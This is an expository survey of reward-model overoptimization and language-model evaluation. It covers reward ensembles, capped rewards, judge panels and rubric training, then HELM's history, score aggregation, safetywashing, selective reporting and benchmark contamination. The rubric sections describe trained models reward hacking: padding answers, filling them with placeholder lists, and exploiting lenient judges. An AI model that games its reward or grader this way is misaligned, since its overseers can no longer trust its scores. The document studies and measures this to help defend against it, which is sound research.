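### Ensembles of reward models

If one proxy fails in this way, several might fail in different ways. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model design with ensembles of five proxies. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and each proxy in the main experiments had 44 million. The proxies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human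 raters.

They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance across members. The last two are conservative because disagreement among members lowers the combined score.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably lower quality. Eliminating overoptimization with a single proxy required a weight 20 times larger, which did lower quality.

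In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. They could then build one ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs and another of five that shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds.

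The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant tasks, so validation accuracy was a poor guide to how differently the models would choose.

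Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, a larger evaluator scored the selected output above the original model's output on 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble using different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with one using different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles using different pretraining seeds.

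Some failures persisted even with the more diverse ensembles. In the assistant task, about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble the share rose to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries in the original data, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

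Eisenstein and colleagues think this happens because training moves outputs far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models then give similar scores, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Their results for different ways of combining the scores fit this account. Taking the mean usually performed best or nearly best, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

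Taking the minimum also requires scores that are comparable across models. Preference data determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. If five models add different constants, the lowest score may just come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

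### Why the two ensemble studies disagree

Coste and colleagues got better results than Eisenstein and colleagues, but better ensembles can't explain the difference, since they used different fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained model, the type that did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. How each study judged quality probably matters more. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies to imitate a gold model, using its labels with some randomly flipped. Many of the resulting mistakes would differ between seeds, and an ensemble can remove those. If the gold model overrated long answers, the experiment would count longer answers as better. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks, so all ensemble members could learn the same misleading cue. They also examined the outputs directly for lists, length and copying, so they could find changes that an evaluator might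 reward.

The studies also differed in training length. Coste and colleagues tracked scores over a fixed number of steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a model partway through training may not have reached the highest reward available at that divergence, which could make an ensemble look safer than it is. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

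The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that ensembles improved results, and that reinforcement learning without a penalty could still overoptimize the ensembles. An ensemble seems likely to remove errors that depend on the seed but leave most of those that come from the data.

When one of the 25 reward models picked the best output, models from other pretraining runs scored that output much lower than it did, while models from the same run scored it nearly as high. A developer who holds back one reward model as a check would therefore do better to pretrain it separately. Training against one reward model also made the models disagree more about the outputs, which could serve as a warning. That warning is less useful once a developer trains against all the models together, because the remaining failures are mostly ones on which the models agree.

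### Capping each component

The reward models in an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing. A developer can instead add up rewards for different qualities, as OpenAI did with several signals in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined such composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Each component stops tracking quality above some score, and their method is meant to keep training from pushing the component past that score.

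Suppose the chatbot company rewards clarity and warmth, and users benefit from more warmth only up to 7 out of 10. A cap at 7 removes the incentive to add more, much like the thresholds in the effort example. Moskovitz and colleagues enforced caps with constrained reinforcement learning, in which the weights on the components are Lagrange multipliers that change during training. In general, such a multiplier makes a component count for more while its score is below the required level and for less once it reaches that level. The algorithm works out the weights after the developer chooses the levels.

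Choosing the levels is difficult because they depend on one another. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between components significantly changed the point at which each one stopped being useful. If warm answers also tend to score well on clarity, a cap the company found by training on warmth alone may be too high or too low when it trains on both. The team reports that capping improved evaluation performance. However, the original experiments used several rule-based rewards, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which tested the method on one learned reward model. Rules may have more predictable limits than reward models learned from human preferences.

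Setting the caps also requires finding out where each component fails. The 2025 paper did this by training models to maximize the reward with no KL penalty and comparing the results with a gold model's scores. Moskovitz and colleagues offer a method that needs less compute because it searches for the caps during a single training run. In both cases, the measure used to set the caps influences training, so it is a less independent check.

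### Panels of language-model judges

Developers now often use general-purpose language models to judge answers, and they can form a panel of models from different companies in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families differed. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

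The errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.391 on average. By the shared-error formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Using judges from different companies helped little, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

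Part of this correlation could come from the labels. Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, and if the majority label was arbitrary, all nine judges may have been marked wrong for giving a sensible answer. Kohli's additional tests suggest that this effect is small. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance, it was worth 1.99. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sentence datasets, assuming that annotators are interchangeable.

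The panel's majority vote got 72.0% of the items right, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple vote on another. However, Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge, and a developer usually won't have them.

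Afrin and Shihab found no advantage in using the best of five reward models over combining the scores of all five. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. The reward models scored the answers, and an exact check showed which were correct. On 120 test problems, the reward model that had done best on separate problems selected a correct answer 9 times. Selecting by the mean of the five scores did so 12 times, and selecting by the minimum 13 times. No rule was distinguishable from the mean, including one that weighted the reward models by how their errors varied together.

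Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over every possible choice of the single judge. Five judges also substantially reduced how much the winning score overstated quality. The gain was small and came from a very limited test with one task, one generator, and a search over 32 candidates. The generator solved only 3% of the problems on a typical try. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the test problems, but even five judges failed to select a correct answer for most of those problems.

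Neither study shows what happens when a model trains against a panel. Afrin and Shihab ran a small training pilot, but three seeds were too few to show a benefit or rule one out. Kohli's judges classified fixed sentences, and nobody was searching for sentences that would fool them. Training can raise the correlation between judges' errors, so a panel under heavy optimization may have fewer than two effective votes.

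### Training on rubrics

A developer can also add criteria instead of judges. In *rubric-based* training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "mentions that the patient should stop taking the drug". A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This has become a standard way to train models on questions without a checkable answer. It is probably the closest that training comes to using a large set of metrics, although the same judge usually marks every criterion.

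Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how models exploit lists of grading criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with about 26 criteria per question in the sample they analyzed. Some runs used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger models on about 92% of criteria. A panel of three stronger models, each from a different company, checked the answers but was not used in training.

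The researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected criteria that the training judge had started marking as met since the last check. With the weaker judge, this *exploitation rate* rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These estimates are conservative because all three panel members had to reject a criterion for it to count.

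The judges made three kinds of errors. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something unstated as if the answer had said it, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions. A second judge of this type would therefore probably make many of the same errors.

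A judge that applies the rubric perfectly avoids these errors, but the rubric can still leave things out. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the medical rubrics, it preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

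The contents of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric asks for. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is the omitted-quality problem from the formal models, and having many criteria did little to prevent it because most of them rewarded the same behavior. The evidence is correlational, and the team ran each configuration only once. Adding criteria that penalize errors and padding would test the explanation more directly.

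Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence and tried to reduce it by rotating the criteria. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

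Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while a better answer tends to do well on whichever criteria remain. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% but hardly changed the peak score. Scores still fell 16.4 points from that peak, so the method prevented only about a quarter of the decline.

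Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is independently removed 50% of the time, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved results further in the experiments. Removing 60% of criteria on medical questions did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining lists no longer covered enough. Giving more weight to the criteria that the training judge found best separated good answers from bad ones also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that this concentrated optimization pressure on the criteria the model was already learning to game.

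Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that does not require a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, generate answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the cheap judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score gave no reason to stop. The measure could help a developer decide when to stop, although a model can learn to answer as it would with the rubric in its prompt and still neglect everything the rubric omits.

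### What a gold model can stand for

The gold models in these experiments play different roles. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Coste and colleagues, the gold model produced the training labels, so its score was correct by definition. That makes it a good stand-in for a target that a proxy learns only from examples, and it can score far more answers than people practically could. Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. But it can't reveal a mismatch between the labels and what people want. If raters reward flattery and the gold model has learned to do the same, a more flattering chatbot counts as an improvement.

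The stronger judges in the rubric experiments did not produce the labels, and they can make errors that matter. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in their gold judge could raise or lower its whole curve but could not make it fall while the training judge's score rose. This is a good reason to trust the direction of the curve more than the size of the gap. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover a bias that grows as the answers change, so they also looked at which criteria and outputs had changed. Another approach is to use a judge with known faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds chosen biases into the training judge, so that researchers know what a model could exploit and can test whether a detector finds it.

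An evaluator that resembles the training judge is likely to miss some failures. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, one trained on the same preference data as their reward models and one that was not. The second detected more cases in which further training made outputs worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, when judging individual criteria, their panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. This agreement is weaker support for the panel's overall preferences, on which their result about incomplete rubrics depends.

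The choice of gold model matters most on open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out evaluators from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an answer that one evaluator rated highly tended to get a lower rating from the other. An experiment on such prompts could therefore show that an ensemble helped or harmed, depending on which evaluator served as the gold model.

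Using a gold score to decide when to stop training also puts some optimization pressure on that score. Yang and colleagues report a peak of 31.2%, but this is the best of about 30 readings, so luck probably raised it a little. Choosing among 30 checkpoints is a small search compared with training, but a developer who reran training many times and kept the run with the highest gold score would need another evaluator to check that run.

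## What HELM and other multi-metric reports have shown

Outside training runs, people mostly see multiple metrics in published tables that compare many models on many tests. In November 2022, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a well-known attempt to report more than accuracy in such a table. Its later history shows which metrics evaluators keep when they have to pay for them and fit them into a ranking.

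### How HELM was built

Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of existing datasets, each with its customary metric. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) instead began by mapping out what people might want to test. They defined a *scenario* as a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as summarizing news articles in English. They chose 16 core scenarios covering six kinds of task, giving priority to those that mattered to users, covered different varieties of English, or were affordable to run.

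HELM measures seven things for each scenario where possible. Accuracy is how often the model is right, and calibration is whether its confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is accuracy after changes such as added typos, and fairness is accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect. Both use the worst result over a set of changes. Bias and toxicity measure stereotypes and offensive language in the output, and efficiency measures the resources used to produce it.

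HELM applies seven metrics across 16 scenarios and covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Earlier evaluations usually measured accuracy on most datasets and measured other qualities, such as toxicity, on separate ones. With HELM, readers can see how toxic a model's output is on the task people would actually use it for, and whether a gain in one quality comes with a loss in another. HELM also includes 26 other scenarios that test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.

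HELM gave every model the same simple prompts, usually with five worked examples, because the format of a question can greatly affect scores. OPT, a model from Meta, scored 79.1% on the HellaSwag benchmark when each answer choice had its own prompt without worked examples, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when the choices appeared together as in an exam.

Bommasani, Liang and Lee's post introducing HELM, *Language Models are Changing AI*, also lists what the team left out, including languages other than English, uses such as copywriting, and metrics for how people and models work together. A list like this doesn't stop optimization from degrading the missing qualities, but it shows readers where a high-scoring model could still be bad.

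### What the grid revealed

HELM's clearest success was probably getting models tested on the same scenarios. Before HELM, the average model had published results on 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0% for 30 models from 12 organizations, and technical problems prevented the rest. The original papers on Google's T5 and Anthropic's early language model had no datasets in common, so nobody could compare the two models directly from those results.

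Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across the scenarios. This is partly because robustness and fairness are both defined as accuracy on altered versions of the same questions, and a model that can't answer a question will rarely answer it with typos added. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three.

But Liang and colleagues also found large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% with the robustness changes. On a test of recognizing toxic comments, the same kind of change cut OPT's accuracy from 50.8% to 24.3% for comments that mentioned White people, and from 51.3% to 8.8% for comments that mentioned Black people.

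The other metrics had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned toward common social prejudices. Somebody who chose the most accurate model on BBQ would therefore have picked one with this bias.

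Bias and toxicity were low on the core scenarios and almost the same for every model. Few of these tasks would provoke offensive output, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models differ. In the targeted tests, every model produced far more offensive output when given toxic prompts. A table can therefore report a metric for every model without testing the behavior the metric is meant to detect.

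ROUGE-L, a standard metric for summarization, scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. It favored models that developers had fine-tuned on the standard datasets, but human raters preferred summaries by models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. They also rated the reference summaries below the models' summaries. Any metric that compares a summary with those references would share this error, so the team needed human raters as an independent check.

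### What the later leaderboards kept

The full grid was expensive, and a year later the same group released a smaller version, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). It dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the simple versions used earlier had correlated well with accuracy, and it dropped calibration because many newer models no longer provided the probabilities behind their answers. Safety was left to a separate benchmark. *HELM Lite* added medicine, law and translation, but each of its ten scenarios had just one accuracy-type score.

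The calibration decision shows how much an outside evaluator depends on developers, who can make a metric impossible to compute by changing what their software returns. The reason for dropping robustness and fairness is more debatable. Dropping these tests saved money, but a metric that agrees with accuracy for 29 models out of 30 may be the only warning about the thirtieth, even if it adds almost nothing to a ranking. Bommasani and colleagues had made a similar point at HELM's launch, when they said that measuring several qualities let them monitor such deviations.

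Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) moved safety to its own leaderboard. This gave safety more detailed attention but abandoned an original HELM principle of measuring every quality on the same tasks. Readers can now look at the capabilities table without seeing the safety results.

*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) narrowed the main table further. It tested 22 models on five scenarios, one each for general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics, and again gave one score per scenario. The project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists bias, toxicity and efficiency among the things the software can measure, and also lists related benchmarks for images, audio and medicine. But the headline tables for general capabilities no longer use most of the software's metrics.

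Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), one of the last leaderboards, put safety back into the average. It ranks models by their mean score on seven benchmarks, including one for safety, so a model can make up for a poor safety result with a good one in grammar. The company Arabic.AI collaborated on the leaderboard, and its own model came first. That need not mean anything improper, and CRFM publishes every request and response for others to inspect, but those records would not show whether a model had trained on the test questions.

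HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* gives no reason, although it cites a lack of bandwidth as the reason for ending support for research collaborations. Volunteers will keep the software running as best they can and still accept code for notable new models and scenarios. They will not add new evaluations to the official leaderboards, which will become less useful as developers release new models.

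### Turning many scores into one ranking

HELM and HELM Lite ranked models by *mean win rate*, the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. Liang and colleagues chose it for HELM Lite because it works even if scenarios use different units, and they considered averaging different metrics dubious. They acknowledged that a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with.

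This dependence can reverse the order of the top models. Suppose a report compares models A and B on five scenarios and then adds a weaker model, C.

| Model | Each of scenarios 1–3 | Each of scenarios 4–5 | Mean score | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 68 | 81.2 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80 | 70 | 76.0 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 50 | 69 | 57.6 | – | 20% |

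At first A leads, because it beats B on three of the five scenarios. Then C is added to the comparison. Nobody would choose C, since it loses to B on every scenario, but it narrowly beats A on the last two. A's win rate is now 60%, the average of 60% against B and 60% against C. B's is 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C. B moves into first place although neither its scores nor A's have changed. If C had scored 67 instead of 69 on the last two scenarios, A would have beaten it on all five and led B by 80% to 70%.

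Xu and colleagues switched to the mean score because win rates depend on which models are in the table, and because small differences in score can flip ranks. The example illustrates both problems. Under the mean score, A stays ahead whatever C scores.

The mean score is also flawed, because scenarios where scores vary widely have more influence on the ranking. In HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its high score in mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on general knowledge and reasoning, while two other models were best at instruction following and dialogue. For a buyer who wanted a system to answer factual questions, the general knowledge score would have been a better guide than the overall ranking.

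A better way of combining scores can't remove these problems entirely. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The result applies to any benchmark that uses only the rank order of the models on each task and has to handle every possible combination of rankings. If a model that beats another on every task must also rank above it overall, and no single task may dictate the overall ranking, then the order of two models must sometimes depend on how other models rank.

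When Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models in HELM's accuracy table and then added the remaining models, the order within the top fifth changed considerably.

The theorem does not apply to benchmarks that average scores, but these benchmarks are sensitive to other irrelevant changes. Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points on one task and trails by 4 on another, so A has the higher mean. If somebody replaces half of the first task's answer key with random answers, A's expected lead on that task shrinks to 3 points. B then moves ahead, even though the models still rank in the same order on each task, because the first task now has less effect on the mean.

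Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity to irrelevant changes in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use ranks. They also measured *diversity*, which is zero if all tasks rank the models identically and one if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. None had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable, and one with random rankings.

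Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change in ranking that irrelevant changes can cause, estimated by search. Typical changes would affect the ranking less, so the figures better describe what a motivated person could achieve than what happens by accident. Some trade-off is also to be expected, because the weights decide who wins only when tasks disagree. The tasks that add the most information therefore also make a single ranking most arbitrary, which supports Thomas and Uminsky's advice to keep metrics separate.

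### How many different things a long list measures

A long list of benchmarks may still measure only a few distinct things. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores. For 27 base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, the figure was 78.3%.

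The benchmarks for chat models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675. If every pair had this correlation, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variation, so the two findings agree well. Twelve such benchmarks behave much like one broad measurement, with smaller differences between them that are partly noise.

Composite indices take advantage of this. The research organization Epoch AI, for example, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines models' results on many benchmarks into one scale. Such an index can summarize general ability well, and one bad benchmark is unlikely to distort it much. But a quality that varies independently of general ability has little effect on the index, so the index is a poor way to detect that a developer has sacrificed that quality.

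Ren and colleagues mainly asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. For each benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between models' safety scores and the general capability score, and many were high. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Researchers had used both to measure how well models align with human preferences. Scores on both also rose with training computation. A company could thus train a bigger model, gain points on such a benchmark and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities.

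This is good advice, although the correlation needs careful interpretation. A benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation of about zero, so a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A high correlation undermines the claim that a better score reflects special work on safety, but the benchmark may still measure something important. More capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes in medicine, for instance, and a hospital would want to know that.

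The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time, and a strong model will beat a tiny one at nearly everything. If general ability produces a correlation of 0.675 between two benchmarks, the correlation falls to 0.34 in a group of models with half the spread in ability, provided everything else varies as before. This may be why different models won different scenarios in HELM Capabilities even though the leaders' mean scores were close. For choosing between two similar models, a long list could contain much more information than the 70% figure suggests.

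Correlations between metrics across existing models are an even weaker guide to what happens when a developer trains on one metric. Even if completeness and correctness usually rise together across models, training can raise one without the other, as it did in the medical rubric experiments.

### Selective reporting

A longer list of tests also gives developers more results to choose from. Suppose ten equally good models take 20 tests, and luck alone decides which model wins each one. Each model will win two tests on average and has an 88% chance of winning at least one. If its developer announces only the wins, the announcement will give a false impression even though every number in it is true. Entering more models can have a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers' top scores on Chatbot Arena appear to rise with the number of models they release, even without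 counting private testing.

Developers have particular freedom in choosing which safety tests to report. Stanford CRFM noted in 2024 that they reported a narrow and idiosyncratic set. Of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Many of the others may have been obscure, outdated or poor, so this doesn't prove that developers hid bad results. But readers usually can't tell whether a result is missing because it was bad or because nobody ran the test.

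Developers can also choose how to run a test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how Google compared its Gemini Ultra model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with a special prompting method and 83.7% with the standard one, but Google compared the 90.04% with a GPT-4 score from the standard method. The special method may be a sensible way to use the model, but in this comparison a gain that came from the prompt appeared to come from the model.

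Reported scores can also differ for reasons other than a developer trying to look good. Xu and colleagues compared results from several sources on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the scores ranged from 51% to 72%. The developer reported 58%, close to HELM's 55% and well below the 72% from an independent leaderboard. Honest differences in method can therefore be larger than the exaggeration a reader might be looking for, which makes selective reporting hard to prove from the scores alone.

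HELM's standard prompts and full grid are a good remedy for both kinds of choice. An independent group decides which tests to run and how, and publishes the poor results along with the good ones. A developer can still quote only its best results in a press release, but anyone can look up the rest.

### Transparency and gaming

HELM's creators aimed for transparency, so that people could see what models do and check how it was measured. They did not set out to make a test that resists gaming. Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that they had only a limited understanding of how much test material the models had already seen in training. They also tested models that developers had built before HELM existed. The correlations they found therefore apply to the monitoring stage and give no direct evidence about what happens once developers start working to raise HELM scores.

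Open benchmarks make cheating easier because developers can download both the questions and the answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small, outdated models, with 23 million to 220 million parameters, directly on the test sets of HELM Lite. In one experiment, they trained on nine of the ten scenarios and held out OpenBookQA for a final check. A model with 69 million parameters beat the best leaderboard result in all nine scenarios, scoring 88.5% on MMLU, for example, against 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 0% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would have done better.

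Testing on nine scenarios from different fields did not help here because the same trick worked on all of them, as in Manheim's warning about extra metrics. The experiment is deliberately extreme. People would immediately suspect a tiny model that beat every leading system, but a strong model that had seen a fifth of the answers would be harder to spot.

Hasan and colleagues did not test fairness, bias, calibration or toxicity, so their result is more about covering many tasks than measuring many qualities. A model that has only memorized a question's exact wording might well fail when the question contains typos, so the robustness test that HELM Lite dropped as redundant could have caught some cheating. It would not have stopped a careful cheat for long, because HELM's code is also public and a developer could train on the altered questions too.

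A developer may not need to train on every test set to top a leaderboard. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, define a leaderboard's robustness as the smallest number of datasets that a developer must train on to reach first place. In the three-model example, suppose C scores 100 on any scenario it trains on. Under mean win rate, C can take first place by training on two of the first three scenarios, which raises its win rate to 60% and leaves B with 50% and A with 40%. Under the mean score, it must train on three. In this case the mean score is somewhat harder to rig, and it is also unaffected by irrelevant models.

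Gordienko and colleagues also prove that choosing which datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The result offers little practical protection, because ten scenarios have only 1,024 possible subsets, and a developer willing to train on more than the minimum can use them all, as Hasan and colleagues nearly did.

Most developers are unlikely to cheat this crudely, but a table can mislead without any cheating if they put their effort into whatever raises their scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this over 40 rounds. Six AI companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, while 51 groups of customers choose among them, partly based on benchmark scores. Language models can play the companies, funders and a regulator, while fixed rules govern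 the customers and the market. Each company's system has six abilities, and the 13 benchmarks weight them differently.

The suite as a whole puts more weight on reasoning and coding than customers do, and too little on communication early in a run and on safety later. A company that follows the scores therefore invests in the wrong mix of qualities, even though the suite has 13 benchmarks. This is a milder form of the omitted-qualities problem, since the suite measures communication and safety but underweights them.

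The simulation also includes a simple kind of selective reporting, in which each company publishes its best score so far. If a company's ability never changed, the best of 40 noisy measurements would overstate that ability by about 2.2 standard errors on average. Adding benchmarks would not cancel this error, because selective reporting raises every published score.

Dave and colleagues used the simulation to compare public benchmarks with private ones, in which both the questions and the weight given to each ability are hidden. They looked at the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best. Private benchmarks narrowed this gap in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities had the most weight. The researchers describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, since they set the customers' needs by hand and the gap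 partly reflects how they built the model.

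## Held-back and rotating tests

Researchers have often written new questions for old tests but have rarely held back a whole metric, so there is much more evidence about held-back questions than about held-back metrics. The chatbot company can use new questions to check whether its accuracy score came from memorized answers. It needs a different measure, such as the follow-up phone call, to find out whether it gained accuracy by giving up something more important.

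### How repeated scoring uses up a hidden test

Hiding a test's questions doesn't fully protect it, because every score a developer receives reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and scores them all on the same 1,000 hidden questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. If the scores are independent and approximately normally distributed, the highest will average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, or about 53%. The variant that got it will still average 50% on new questions.

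Real variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, which makes the illusory gain smaller. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain falls from 3.2 points to 1.6. For independent variants, using 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 would also reduce it, to about 1 point.

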